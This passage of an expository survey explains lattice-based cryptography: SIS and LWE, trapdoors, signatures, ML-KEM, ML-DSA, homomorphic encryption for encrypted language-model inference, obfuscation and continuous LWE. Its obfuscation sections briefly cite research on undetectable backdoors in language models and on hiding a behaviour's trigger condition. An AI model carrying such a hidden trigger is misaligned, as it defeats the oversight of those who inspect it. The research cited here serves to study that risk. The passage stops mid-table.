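Deployed schemes often fall outside the theorems. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) describes ML-KEM as the most widely deployed key exchange designed to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM works modulo 3329, and its middle parameter set has secrets with 768 coordinates and errors between −2 and 2. Regev's condition would require errors with a width of about 55, or a standard deviation of about 22. ML-KEM also uses structured lattices, which his theorem does not cover as it stands.

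Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2016), in *Another Look at Tightness II*, call large tightness gaps "a vexing issue in cryptography" and complain that leading researchers often fail to take them seriously enough. Lattice-based cryptography is one of their examples. One reason for concern is that a gap can conceal a real attack, as has happened with message authentication codes, the short tags that protect data against tampering. The natural proof that a code secure for one user is also secure for many is loose, and some attacks on many users at once exploit this gap.

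Defenders of worst-case reductions reply that the theorems serve a different purpose, which is to show that the keys come from a sound distribution. Cai and Cusick (1999) and the survey *Lattice-based Cryptography* both contrast this with RSA, where even a proof that factoring is hard in the worst case would give users no guarantee about their own keys.

The reply is good as far as the form of the problem goes. If uniformly random matrices with Gaussian errors had a structural flaw that made LWE easy at all large sizes, the same flaw would give a fast quantum algorithm that works on every lattice. No such theorem covered Soliloquy's special keys. But the reduction is too loose to rule out an attack that still takes time exponential in $n$ but runs a trillion times faster than expected at $n = 1000$. Designers therefore choose key sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks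 on SIS and LWE would take.

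## Which cryptographic tools rest on lattice problems

SIS and LWE are useful in cryptography because a designer can generate a hard instance together with its solution, publish the instance and keep the solution secret. The secret, called a trapdoor, lets its owner easily do a task that is as hard as SIS or LWE for anyone without it.

### Planting short vectors in a random matrix

Someone who draws a whole matrix $A$ at random has no advantage in solving SIS for it. To know a solution, she has to choose it before she completes the matrix. She draws every column except the last at random, which gives a matrix $\bar A$. She then picks a random vector $x$ of zeros and ones and sets the last column to $-\bar A x$ modulo $q$. The vector $(x, 1)$ solves SIS for the whole matrix.

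The SIS example with $q = 13$ could have arisen this way if she also allowed −1 as an entry of $x$. Its first three columns were (3,8), (5,11) and (9,2). With the secret (1,1,−1) they combine to (−1,17), whose negative modulo 13 is the fourth column, (1,9).

With only three columns in front, an observer could try every possible secret. With enough columns, even an observer with unlimited time learns almost nothing from looking at the matrix. For $n = 2$ and $q = 13$ there are 169 possible last columns. If 30 random columns come before the last one, there are $2^{30}$ choices of $x$, so each possible last column arises from about six million of them. A standard result called the leftover hash lemma bounds the total variation distance between a planted matrix and a truly random one by

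$$\tfrac12\sqrt{q^n/2^m},$$

where $m$ is the number of columns in front. Here this is about 0.0002, and every two further columns halve it.

Some tools need a stronger trapdoor, which gives a short solution of $Ax \equiv u$ for every target $u$. Ajtai showed in 1999 how to generate a random matrix together with a full basis of short vectors, which is enough for this. Micciancio and Peikert (2011), in *Trapdoors for Lattices*, gave a simpler and more efficient method based on powers of two. For a single row modulo 16, the owner could draw 5 and 11 at random and choose four more entries to get

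$$A = (5, 11, 12, 7, 4, 14).$$

Her trapdoor consists of four short combinations of these entries:

- 5 + 12 ≡ 1
- 11 + 7 ≡ 2
- 5 + 11 + 4 ≡ 4
- 5 − 11 + 14 ≡ 8

To reach the target 13, she writes it in binary as 1 + 4 + 8 and adds the corresponding combinations. This gives $x = (3,0,1,0,1,1)$, and 15 + 12 + 4 + 14 = 45 ≡ 13. Anyone can solve a problem this small, but with hundreds of rows, a person without the trapdoor must solve a version of SIS with a nonzero target.

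### Hashing

Ajtai's hash function maps a bit string $x$ to $Ax$ modulo $q$. If two different inputs have the same hash, their difference is an SIS solution. In the example, (0,0,1,0) and (1,1,0,1) both hash to (9,2), and subtracting the first from the second gives the planted solution (1,1,−1,1).

Whoever planted that solution can produce collisions at will, and if the matrix has enough columns, inspecting it would not reveal the solution. Users of a hash function can avoid this problem by taking the matrix from a public source of random-looking numbers, such as the digits of π. In Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem, the trainer of a neural network draws the random weights and has a similar advantage over everyone else.

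### Signatures

A signature scheme takes a message and a secret key and produces a signature that anyone can check with the matching public key. For example, an AI developer can sign a file of model weights so that users can tell whether their copy is the one the developer released.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Halevi proposed a lattice-based signature scheme in the 1990s. The signer hashed the message to a point in space and used a secret short basis to find a nearby lattice point, which served as the signature. The scheme had no security proof, and in 2006 Nguyen and Regev showed how to recover the secret key from a large collection of signatures. The difference between the hashed point and the signature always fell inside a cell whose edges were the secret basis vectors, so enough signatures revealed the shape of the cell.

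*How to Use a Short Basis* (Gentry, Peikert and Vaikuntanathan, 2008) shows how to use a secret short basis without revealing it. The public key is a random matrix $A$, and the secret key is a short basis for its lattice of SIS solutions.

1. The signer hashes the message to a target $u$ of $n$ numbers modulo $q$.
2. She uses the short basis to draw a random short vector $x$ with $Ax \equiv u$.
3. The verifier checks that $Ax \equiv u$ and that $x$ is short.

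Gentry and his coauthors improve how the signer draws $x$ by randomizing an older algorithm by Babai. Babai's algorithm finds a nearby lattice point by repeatedly moving to the nearest of several parallel planes of lattice points. Their version chooses the plane at random, with nearer planes more likely. They prove that the result follows a discrete Gaussian distribution whose width depends on the length of the basis vectors but not on their directions. Any other sufficiently short basis would give the same distribution, so the signatures contain no information about which basis the signer has.

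This also makes a security proof possible. The prover receives a random matrix $A$ without a trapdoor and must give a forger signatures on messages of his choice. For each message, she first draws a short Gaussian vector $x$, then declares $Ax$ to be the message's hash. Since $Ax$ is almost uniformly random, it looks like an ordinary hash to the forger. When he forges a signature $x'$ on a new message, she already has a short vector $x$ with $Ax = Ax'$, so the difference $x - x'$ is short and solves SIS if it is nonzero. It almost certainly is, because many short vectors have the same image and the forger does not know which one she drew.

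The prover could choose the hash values because the proof uses the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as a random function that she controls. A real hash function is a fixed public program, so the security of the signatures depends on both the hardness of SIS and the assumption that this idealisation is harmless. Turning a forger into an SIS solver loses almost no efficiency, unlike turning an SIS solver into an algorithm for worst-case lattice problems.

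The signer must also avoid giving two different signatures for the same target. Their difference would be a short solution of $Ax \equiv 0$, which is part of what the trapdoor is supposed to keep secret.

### Encrypting one bit

In Regev's encryption scheme the secret key is an LWE secret and the public key is a list of LWE samples. The example from the last section, with $q = 23$ and secret (4,7), gives this public key:

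- (2,5) with 21
- (7,1) with 12
- (9,14) with 18
- (11,6) with 18

To encrypt a bit, the sender adds up a random subset of the samples. If the bit is 1, he also adds 11, about half of $q$, to the last number. Suppose he picks the first, second and fourth samples. They add up to (20,12) with 51, which is 5 modulo 23. Adding 11 gives (20,12) with 16 as the encryption of 1.

The key holder computes 20·4 + 12·7 = 164, which is 3 modulo 23, and subtracts 3 from 16 to get 13. This is closer to 11 than to 0, so the bit is 1. If the sender had encrypted 0, the result would have been 5 − 3 = 2. In both cases the result is off by 2 because the errors in the chosen samples add up to 2. Decryption works as long as the total error stays below about $q/4$.

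The security proof first replaces the public key with uniformly random numbers, a change no efficient attacker would notice if LWE is hard. The sum of a random subset is then almost uniformly random, by the leftover hash lemma. Adding 11 to a uniformly random number leaves it uniformly random, so the ciphertext contains almost no information about the bit.

This argument covers only attackers who read ciphertexts. An attacker who can also submit altered ciphertexts and learn how they decrypt can break the scheme. He increases the last number in a ciphertext until the decrypted bit changes, which tells him the size of the error. Subtracting the error leaves an exact linear equation in the secret, and with a few hundred such equations he can solve for the key.

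### ML-KEM and ML-DSA

The US standards agency NIST published ML-KEM, for agreeing on encryption keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, in August 2024. Patton and Schwabe explain ML-KEM by analogy with the older Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Alice and Bob share a public square matrix $A$. Alice picks a short secret $s$ and sends $t = As + e$, where $e$ is a small error. Bob picks a short secret $r$ and sends $u = r^{T}A + e'$. Alice then computes $u s$ and Bob computes $r^{T}t$. Both values are close to $r^{T}As$, which an eavesdropper cannot compute if LWE is hard. Bob uses his value to hide the bits of a key, much as in Regev's scheme. To stop attacks with altered ciphertexts, Alice re-encrypts the bits she decrypted and rejects the ciphertext if the result differs.

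A plain LWE matrix of the size used in ML-KEM's middle version would have 768 × 768, or 589,824, entries. ML-KEM divides the matrix into nine blocks and fills each block with shifted copies of a single column, changing the sign of entries that wrap around. Nine columns of 256 numbers, 2,304 in all, determine the entire matrix. LWE with matrices of this form is called Module-LWE, and the version with a single block is Ring-LWE. A key exchange still takes 2,272 bytes, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic-curve scheme. In a guide published by the network company Cloudflare, Patton and Schwabe report that by 2025 more than 35% of the non-automated encrypted web traffic at Cloudflare used encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

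ML-DSA uses the same kind of structured matrix but does not need a trapdoor that works for every target. In simplified form, the signer has a short secret $s$ and publishes $t = As$. For each message, she picks a random short $y$, hashes $Ay$ together with the message to get a small challenge $c$, and publishes $z = y + cs$. The verifier computes $Az - ct$, which equals $Ay$, and checks that hashing it with the message gives $c$.

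Without filtering, $z$ would leak information about $s$, so the signer discards some attempts. Suppose each entry of $y$ is uniform between −100 and 100 and each entry of $cs$ is at most 5 in absolute value. If she keeps $z$ only when all its entries lie between −95 and 95, every permitted value is equally likely whatever $s$ is. The security of ML-DSA depends on the hardness of Module-LWE, which hides the secret, and of the corresponding version of SIS, which prevents forgery. It also relies on an idealised hash function.

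### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets someone without the key compute on encrypted data. *FESC* (2026), a system for encrypted inference, states the defining property as

$$\mathsf{Dec}_{sk}(\mathsf{Eval}_{evk}(f, \mathsf{Enc}_{pk}(x))) \approx f(x).$$

In fully homomorphic encryption, the client encrypts $x$ with the public key $pk$. The server applies $f$ to the ciphertext using a public evaluation key $evk$, and the client decrypts the result with the secret key $sk$. Craig Gentry proposed the first plausible scheme in 2009.

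Regev's scheme already allows encrypted bits to be added. The second and third samples add up to (16,15) with 7, an encryption of 0. Adding this to the encryption of 1 above gives (13,4) with 0. The key holder computes 13·4 + 4·7 = 80, which is 11 modulo 23, and subtracts 11 from 0 to get −11, which is 12 modulo 23. This is close to 11, the value that encodes 1, so the sum decrypts to 1. Its error is 1, the sum of the separate errors 2 and −1.

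Multiplication is harder. In a scheme that Gentry, Sahai and Waters published in 2013, an encryption of a number $\mu$ is, roughly, a matrix $C$ with $sC = \mu s + e$, where $s$ is the secret row vector and $e$ is a small error. Multiplying two such matrices gives

$$sC_1C_2 = (\mu_1 s + e_1)C_2 = \mu_1\mu_2\, s + \mu_1 e_2 + e_1 C_2 .$$

The product of the ciphertexts therefore encrypts the product of the numbers, as long as the last two terms are small. The term $\mu_1 e_2$ is small if the numbers are bits. To keep $e_1C_2$ small, the scheme writes the entries of $C_2$ in binary, using the same powers of two as Micciancio and Peikert's trapdoors.

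The error grows with each multiplication until decryption fails. A larger modulus leaves room for more multiplications, but it makes the original error smaller relative to the modulus. By Regev's theorem, the security proof then has to assume that lattice problems are hard at a larger approximation factor.

Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, refreshes a ciphertext without revealing the message. Decryption is a computation that takes a ciphertext $c$ and the secret key and returns the message. The server has $c$ and an encryption of the secret key, which the client provided, so it can run decryption homomorphically on the encrypted key, with $c$ as a known constant. The output is a new encryption of the same message, and its error depends on the decryption procedure rather than on the error in $c$.

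Publishing a key encrypted under itself requires an extra assumption, known as circular security. Ordinary security proofs cover messages that someone could have written without knowing the secret key, which excludes the key itself. Nobody has derived circular security for these schemes from LWE, but no attack on it is known. A designer can avoid the assumption by using a chain of independent keys and encrypting each one under the next. LWE is then sufficient, but the designer has to fix the maximum number of refreshes in advance and publish more key material for each.

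### Running a language model on an encrypted prompt

In encrypted inference, a client sends an encrypted prompt to a server, which runs a model on it and returns an encrypted result. Most recent systems use CKKS, a fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) scheme based on Ring-LWE. CKKS works with approximate real numbers and treats the encryption error like a rounding error. In *Cachemir* (2026), one ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers, and an operation on it acts on all of them at once.

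In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how a client and a server divide the work of running Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. The client splits the prompt into tokens, looks up the vector for each token, and encrypts the vectors. The server holds the model's weights unencrypted and multiplies them with the encrypted vectors. Everything that depends on the prompt stays encrypted until the client decrypts the final result.

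CKKS can add and multiply encrypted numbers, but it cannot directly exponentiate or divide by them. The server therefore replaces the model's nonlinear functions with polynomials. For softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights adding up to 1, Fan and colleagues use the identity

$$\mathrm{softmax}(2x)_i = \frac{\mathrm{softmax}(x)_i^2}{\sum_j \mathrm{softmax}(x)_j^2}.$$

If the weights for $x$ are 0.6 and 0.4, their squares are 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing each square by their sum gives 0.69 and 0.31, the weights for $2x$. The server starts with scores scaled down enough that a simple polynomial approximates the exponential well, then doubles them several times. It also approximates the division with a polynomial.

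Each polynomial is accurate only on a limited interval. Fan and colleagues measure the range of values on ordinary text and widen it by a factor of 1.2. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee every prompt will stay inside the range. A wider interval would be safer, but it requires higher-degree polynomials and therefore more encrypted multiplications.

Their system processes a 128-token prompt in 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, and uses 58.9 GiB of its memory. An adaptation of an earlier method took 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware, much of it spent converting the model's weights into a form that CKKS can multiply with ciphertexts. The new system reuses the converted weights more often.

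You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, report faster results from a compiler that divides the computation among several GPUs:

| Model | One H100 | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 15.0 s | 4.94 s |
| Llama-3-8B, 128 private tokens | 94.5 s | 25.3 s |

Eight GPUs are less than four times as fast as one because some steps have to wait for others and the GPUs have to exchange data. The Llama figures cover only reading the prompt, and generating an answer takes further computation for every token.

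Without encryption, an H100 could process the same prompt in a few milliseconds, since reading 16 GB of weights at its memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second takes about five milliseconds. Encryption thus slows the computation by a factor on the order of ten thousand.

Zhang, Zheng and Bao (2025) reach 1.61 seconds per token in *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* by encrypting much less. They assume the base model is public and only a small fine-tuned addition is private. The client runs the six-billion-parameter base model itself and sends encrypted data to the server only for the private part. This suits a company whose only secret is its fine-tuning, but the client needs enough hardware to run most of the model.

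Fan and colleagues' privacy guarantee assumes that the server follows the protocol, and it does not cover the length of the prompt or the model's weights. A dishonest server could run a different model, and the encryption would not help the client detect this. The client should also not return exact decrypted numbers to the server. In CKKS, such a number includes the encryption error, so a server that also has the ciphertext can write equations for the secret key that contain no unknown error.

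The guarantee is also computational, so it may not last. A server can store encrypted prompts indefinitely and read them if someone later finds a fast algorithm for Ring-LWE at these sizes.

### Obfuscating programs

An obfuscator turns a program into another with the same behaviour whose code is hard to understand. LWE is enough to build one for compute-and-compare programs, which contain a function $f$ and a secret value $y$. On input $x$, such a program computes $f(x)$ and, if the result equals $y$, accepts or releases a stored message. The simplest example is a password check, where $f(x) = x$.

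In 2017, Wichs and Zirdelis, and independently Goyal, Koppula and Waters, showed how to obfuscate, under LWE, programs that output a message only on inputs $x$ for which $f(x) = y$. The programmer generates a series of random matrices with trapdoors, uses the trapdoors to compute short matrices that lead from one random matrix to the next, and publishes the short matrices as the program. Anyone can run it by multiplying the matrices that correspond to the input. As long as $y$ is hard to predict even for someone who knows $f$, an efficient reader of the code learns nothing about $f$, $y$ or the message except their sizes. This condition is necessary because if the program checks a four-digit PIN, for example, anyone can find the PIN by running the program on all 10,000 possibilities.

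As far as anyone knows, obfuscating arbitrary programs requires assumptions beyond LWE. The usual goal is indistinguishability obfuscation, which means that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed it in 2021 from several well-studied assumptions. One of them concerns elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer would break it. Proposals that use only lattices need new assumptions besides LWE.

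*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) proves that an indistinguishability obfuscator for Boolean circuits could be used to build one for neural networks. The construction translates the network into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and translates it back. The circuit obfuscator is not known to follow from a lattice assumption alone, so worst-case lattice hardness does not support this result.

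### Which tools worst-case hardness supports

The tools need the following assumptions.

| Tool | Exact assumption | Use in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ajtai's hash function | SIS | Fingerprints of weight files and datasets |
| Signatures of Gentry and colleagues | SIS, idealised hash function | Proving who released a model |
| ML-DSA | Module-LWE and Module-SIS at fixed sizes, idealised hash function | Proving who released a model |
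| Regev's encryption | LWE | Basis for homomorphic schemes |
| ML-KEM | Module-LWE at fixed sizes, idealised hash functions | Protecting prompts and weights in transit |
| FHE with a chain of keys | LWE | Encrypted inference in principle |
| CKKS with bootstrapping | Ring-LWE at fixed sizes, circular security | Encrypted inference in practice |
| Compute-and-compare obfuscation | LWE | Hiding the condition that triggers a behaviour |
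| Indistinguishability obfuscation | More than LWE | Hiding how a model works |

The reductions of Ajtai and Regev give a worst-case guarantee for the tools that need only SIS or LWE, when the parameters satisfy the reductions' conditions. Gentry and colleagues base the security of their signatures on the assumption that SIVP or GapSVP is hard to approximate within small polynomial factors.

Ring-LWE and Module-LWE also have worst-case theorems, but these rely on the hardness of problems on lattices with the corresponding symmetry. An algorithm that found short vectors only in symmetric lattices could therefore break ML-KEM, ML-DSA and CKKS, even if finding them in general lattices remained hard.

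SWIFFT, a fast hash function based on a structured version of SIS, is another case in which a worst-case theorem gives no protection at the size in use. The theorem starts from lattices of dimension 64, where finding fairly short vectors takes only moderate computation. Even so, the best attacks known when SWIFFT was proposed would have needed an estimated $2^{100}$ operations to find a collision.

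In encrypted inference the dimension is much larger, but so is the modulus. *Cachemir* uses polynomials with 65,536 coefficients and a modulus of 1,763 bits. If the errors are only a few units, they are too small for Regev's theorem. Putting them into his formula anyway gives an approximation factor of more than $2^{1750}$, roughly the 110th power of the dimension. Assuming hardness at this factor is far stronger than assuming it at the factor of about $n^{1.5}$ behind Regev's encryption. The claim that these parameters give 128-bit security comes from the Homomorphic Encryption Standard, which bases its recommended sizes on how much computation the best known attacks require. At 128-bit security, an attack would take about $2^{128}$ operations.

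## Lattice hardness for Gaussian data and for learning

Encryption provides functions that are hard to learn. Anyone with a public key can encrypt random bits to produce any number of examples, each pairing a ciphertext with its bit. A learning algorithm that could use these examples to predict the bit for a new ciphertext would break the encryption, yet the holder of the secret key can compute the bit easily. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2023) traces this idea to Kearns and Valiant in the 1990s. Klivans and Sherstov later applied it to encryption based on LWE, proving that if LWE is hard, so is learning an intersection of halfspaces (a halfspace is all the points on one side of a plane).

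Ciphertexts are unusual training data, however. LWE samples are uniformly random vectors of integers modulo $q$, where $q-1$ and 0 are neighbours. Most machine-learning models take real numbers as inputs, and theorists often study them on Gaussian data. A function that is hard to learn from ciphertexts might be easy to learn from Gaussian vectors. Ruling this out requires hiding the secret in Gaussian vectors.

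### Continuous LWE

Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced a version of LWE that does this, called CLWE. The secret is a direction $w$, a vector of length 1 in $n$-dimensional space. Each sample consists of a Gaussian vector $y$ of width 1 and the number

$$z = \gamma\langle y, w\rangle + e \bmod 1,$$

where $e$ is a Gaussian error of width $\beta$. As $y$ moves along the secret direction, $z$ runs from 0 to 1 and starts again each time $y$ has covered a distance of $1/\gamma$.

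With $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\gamma = 5$, four samples could be:

- (0.5, −0.2) with 0.71
- (0.1, 0.3) with 0.48
- (−0.4, 0.35) with 0.21
- (0.4, 0.2) with 0.01

For the first one, the inner product is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. Multiplying by 5 gives 0.70, and the error adds 0.01.

In search CLWE, the task is to find $w$. In decision CLWE, the task is to distinguish CLWE samples from pairs in which $z$ is uniformly random and independent of $y$. The density $\gamma$ corresponds to $\alpha q$ in LWE, the absolute size of the errors, and $\beta$ corresponds to the noise rate $\alpha$, so the ratio $\gamma/\beta$ corresponds to the modulus $q$.

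The homogeneous version drops the number $z$. It consists of the vectors $y$ whose $z$ is close to 0, such as the last of the four above. For these vectors $\gamma\langle y,w\rangle$ is close to a whole number, so they lie near parallel planes spaced $1/\gamma$ apart. The probability density at $y$ is proportional to

$$e^{-\pi\|y\|^2}\sum_{k} e^{-\pi(k-\gamma\langle y,w\rangle)^2/\beta^2},$$

where $k$ runs over all whole numbers. The first factor is an ordinary Gaussian and the sum cuts it into layers about $\beta/\gamma$ thick, which Bruna and his coauthors call "Gaussian pancakes". The layers continue without end in both directions, but the outer ones hold almost no points.

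Because $z$ is never exactly 0, Bruna's group converts CLWE samples into homogeneous ones by keeping each sample with a probability that falls off as $z$ moves away from 0, following a Gaussian of width $\delta$. This keeps at least a fraction $\delta/4$ of the samples and thickens the layers as if the error had width $\sqrt{\beta^2+\delta^2}$ instead of $\beta$.

Someone who knows $w$ can see the layers immediately by plotting $\langle y,w\rangle$, but they are very hard to see without it. For example, when $n = 400$ and $\gamma = 40$, the layers are 0.025 apart. Plotting the data along a direction at an angle $\theta$ to $w$ adds Gaussian noise of width $\sin\theta$, which blurs the layers unless the angle is below about 1.4 degrees. In 400 dimensions, a random direction is that close to $w$ with probability below $10^{-600}$.

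The data are still statistically far from Gaussian. Bruna and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the layered distribution and an ordinary Gaussian exceeds 1/2 whenever $\beta < 1/32$ and $\gamma \ge 1$. An algorithm with unlimited time could find the layers by trying every direction, so they are hidden only from efficient algorithms.

### From worst-case lattices to CLWE

The main theorem of *Continuous LWE* requires

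$$\gamma \ge 2\sqrt n, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1,$$

and a ratio $\gamma/\beta$ that is at most polynomial in $n$. Under these conditions, an efficient algorithm for decision CLWE yields an efficient quantum algorithm for GapSVP and SIVP on every $n$-dimensional lattice, within a factor of $\tilde O(n/\beta)$. With $\gamma$ in place of $\alpha q$ and $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$, this is essentially Regev's theorem for LWE.

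Like Regev's, the proof makes Gaussian lattice samples narrower round by round, and in each round the solver helps to find the dual vector closest to a given target. The two proofs differ in how they turn this task into samples for the solver:

1. The prover has a target $u + v$, where $u$ is an unknown dual vector and $v$ is a short unknown offset.
2. She takes a lattice point $y$ of width $r$ and computes its inner product with the target modulo 1. Since $\langle y,u\rangle$ is a whole number, the result is $\langle y,v\rangle$ modulo 1.
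3. She adds Gaussian noise to $y$, so that it no longer lies on the lattice, and a little noise to the inner product.
4. She rescales $y$ to width 1. The pair is now a CLWE sample whose secret direction is the direction of $v$ and whose density $\gamma$ is about $r\|v\|$.
5. A solver that finds $v$ also gives her the dual vector, because she can subtract $v$ from the target.

In the earlier example for Regev's reduction, the target was (4.02, 7.02) and the nearest dual vector was (4,7). The lattice points (25,28), (7,1), (−37,−9) and (34,6) have inner products 297.06, 35.16, −211.92 and 178.80 with the target, which are 0.06, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.80 modulo 1. The offset (0.02, 0.02) alone gives the same four numbers modulo 1. For example, 25·0.02 + 28·0.02 = 1.06, which reduces to 0.06. Regev's version keeps the whole-number part modulo $q$ and treats the rest as error, while the CLWE version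 discards the whole-number part and uses the rest to look for the offset.

A decision solver does not output $v$, so the prover has to find it by trial and error. She guesses an offset and subtracts it from the target. The samples she then produces depend on the difference between her guess and the true offset, and after a random rotation the solver's rate of yes answers depends only on the length of that difference. She can therefore use this rate to check whether a small random change has brought her guess closer. Enough such steps bring it exponentially close, and simple rounding then recovers $v$. Peikert, Regev and Stephens-Davidowitz had developed this guided random walk for LWE.

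The method finds the nearest dual vector for targets within roughly $\gamma/r$ of the dual lattice. As before, Regev's quantum step then at least halves the width of the distribution of lattice points if $\gamma \ge 2\sqrt n$.

Before CLWE, Ajtai and Dwork had based a 1997 encryption scheme on a similar problem, in which a direction is hidden in layered data, but their layers were exponentially close together. In CLWE the spacing can be as large as $1/(2\sqrt n)$. The results on Gaussian mixtures depend on this wider spacing, because exponentially many layers would require exponentially many mixture components.

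### From LWE to CLWE directly

Gupte and colleagues found a shorter reduction that converts LWE samples into CLWE samples without going back to lattices. It starts from $m$ LWE samples in dimension $n$, with errors of width $\sigma$ and a secret integer vector $s$ of length exactly $R$.

1. Add a small Gaussian error to each $b$, so that the errors become real numbers.
2. Add a small Gaussian vector to each $a$, so that its entries are uniformly distributed over all real numbers from 0 to $q$. This increases the error by the inner product of the added vector with $s$, which stays small because $s$ is short.
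3. Divide $a$ and $b$ by $q$.
4. Add a random whole number to each entry of $a/q$, chosen so that the entry becomes Gaussian with a width $\tau$ of about $\sqrt{\ln n + \ln m}$. Because $s$ consists of whole numbers, the inner product modulo 1 does not change.
5. Divide the vector by $\tau$ and the secret by $R$, then apply the same random rotation to all the vectors.

The result is CLWE with $\gamma = R\tau$ and $\beta$ about $\sigma/q$. The reduction needs $\sigma$ to be at least about $3R\tau$.

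For example, let $q = 10$ and $s = (1,-1)$, and suppose that after the first two steps a sample consists of (7.3, 2.9) and 4.5. The exact value would be 7.3 − 2.9 = 4.4. Dividing by 10 gives (0.73, 0.29) and 0.45, and the exact value becomes 0.44. Subtracting 1 from the first entry and adding 1 to the second gives (−0.27, 1.29). Its inner product with $s$ is −1.56, which is still 0.44 modulo 1.

An ordinary LWE secret is a random vector modulo $q$, which is much too long for this. A reduction by Micciancio first replaces it with a secret whose entries are all 1 or −1. This raises the dimension, as the zero-one secrets of Brakerski and colleagues also do, here from $\ell$ to some $n$ greater than $\ell\log_2 q$. The new secret has length $\sqrt n$, so $\gamma$ is about $\sqrt n$ times a logarithmic factor, close to the minimum in the quantum theorem.

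The secret can be shorter still if most of its entries are 0. Gupte's group extended Micciancio's reduction to secrets with exactly $k$ nonzero entries, each 1 or −1, which have length $\sqrt k$. In a million dimensions, with $k = 100$, the length is 10 instead of 1,000. There are still at least $10^{400}$ such secrets, more than the $10^{300}$ possible LWE secrets of 100 numbers modulo 1,000. The errors grow by a factor of only about $2\sqrt k$, whatever the dimension. If the factor grew with $n$, the reduction would have to assume that LWE is hard at a much smaller noise rate, which is a stronger assumption.

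Since $\gamma$ is proportional to the length of the secret, sparse secrets give CLWE with far fewer layers. If LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm, CLWE is hard with $\gamma = n^{\varepsilon}$ for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. If LWE also has no subexponential-time algorithm, CLWE is hard even when $\gamma$ is only slightly larger than $\sqrt{\log n}$.

### When the direction is easy to find

The value $\sqrt{\log n}$ is close to the limit, because the layers slightly change the variance of the data. An ordinary Gaussian of width 1 has variance $1/(2\pi)$, about 0.159, in every direction. Homogeneous CLWE has the same variance in every direction except $w$, where it differs by an amount on the order of $\gamma^2 e^{-\pi\gamma^2}$. For very thin layers, this difference is about 0.08 at $\gamma = 1$, 0.00003 at $\gamma = 2$ and $4\cdot 10^{-33}$ at $\gamma = 5$.

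The algorithm of Bruna and colleagues estimates the covariance matrix from samples and looks for a direction with an unusual variance. It takes $e^{O(\gamma^2)}$ samples and a similar amount of time, which is polynomial when $\gamma$ is at most about $\sqrt{\log n}$ and subexponential when $\gamma = n^{\varepsilon}$ with $\varepsilon$ below 1/2. At $\gamma = 2\sqrt n$, where the quantum theorem applies, it takes exponential time, so it does not contradict the lattice assumption. Arora and Ge's 2011 algorithm for LWE has the same running time with $\alpha q$ in place of $\gamma$.

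CLWE also becomes easy without noise. A one-dimensional version with an unknown slope $c$ shows why. Suppose $c$ is below 50 and two samples satisfy $z = cy$ modulo 1:

- $y = 0.31$ with $z = 0.263$
- $y = 0.46$ with $z = 0.358$

Three times the first minus twice the second gives 0.01 for $y$ and 0.073 for $z$. Since $0.01c$ is less than 1/2, it has not wrapped around, so $0.01c = 0.073$ and $c = 7.3$. In $n$ dimensions, the attacker needs an integer combination of $n+1$ Gaussian vectors that is almost zero. The LLL algorithm, which Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász published in 1982, finds one in polynomial time. Each combination gives an exact linear equation in $w$, and $n$ such equations determine $w$.

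This method is sensitive to errors because the combination multiplies them by its coefficients. In the example, an error of 0.01 in the first $z$ changes the answer from 7.3 to 10.3. In high dimensions the coefficients are exponentially large, so the attack works only if $\beta$ is zero or exponentially small. The hardness theorems require $\beta$ to be at least one over a polynomial, because $\gamma/\beta$ must be polynomially bounded.

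Evidence that does not depend on lattices also supports hardness in the range between these easy cases. A statistical query algorithm never sees individual samples and can only ask for the average of a function over the data distribution, with an answer that may be off by a given tolerance. Many common learning methods work this way or can be adapted to do so. Bruna et al. prove, without any assumption, that when $\gamma$ is at least on the order of $\sqrt n$, such an algorithm needs exponentially many queries to detect the layers, even with exponentially small tolerance. This result does not cover methods that combine individual samples, such as the LLL attack, so most of the evidence for hardness still comes from the lattice assumption.

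The reduction also offers a possible way to attack lattice problems. Bruna and his coauthors originally studied CLWE because they hoped that methods for learning Gaussian mixtures might lead to better quantum algorithms for these problems. Some existing learning algorithms applied to CLWE or something close to it, but as of 2020 none improved on the known lattice algorithms.

### Learning mixtures of Gaussians

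In a Gaussian mixture, each data point comes from one of $g$ Gaussians, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. Efficient algorithms can recover the components if they are far enough apart. If they are close together, recovering them can take a number of samples exponential in $g$, so theorists often study density estimation instead, where the learner only has to output a function close to the density of the mixture. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart showed in 2017 that a polynomial number of samples contains enough information for this, but the algorithms known when Gupte and colleagues wrote in 2022 took time that grows at least like $n^g$.

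Homogeneous CLWE is a Gaussian mixture with one component per layer. Cutting off the outermost layers leaves $\gamma$ components, up to a logarithmic factor, and a polynomial number of samples is too few to detect the change.

A density estimator can therefore solve homogeneous CLWE. The reduction runs the estimator on the unknown data, draws about five points from an ordinary Gaussian, and compares the estimated and Gaussian densities at each point. If the data were Gaussian, the two agree to within about 3%. If the data were layered, most of the points fall between the layers, where the estimate is far below the Gaussian density. The components barely overlap and can in principle be told apart, so overlap does not explain why density estimation is hard.

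With $\gamma = 2\sqrt n$ this shows that mixtures of about $\sqrt n$ Gaussians are hard to learn. The sparse secrets of Gupte's group lower the number:

| Result | Assumption | Components | Samples allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
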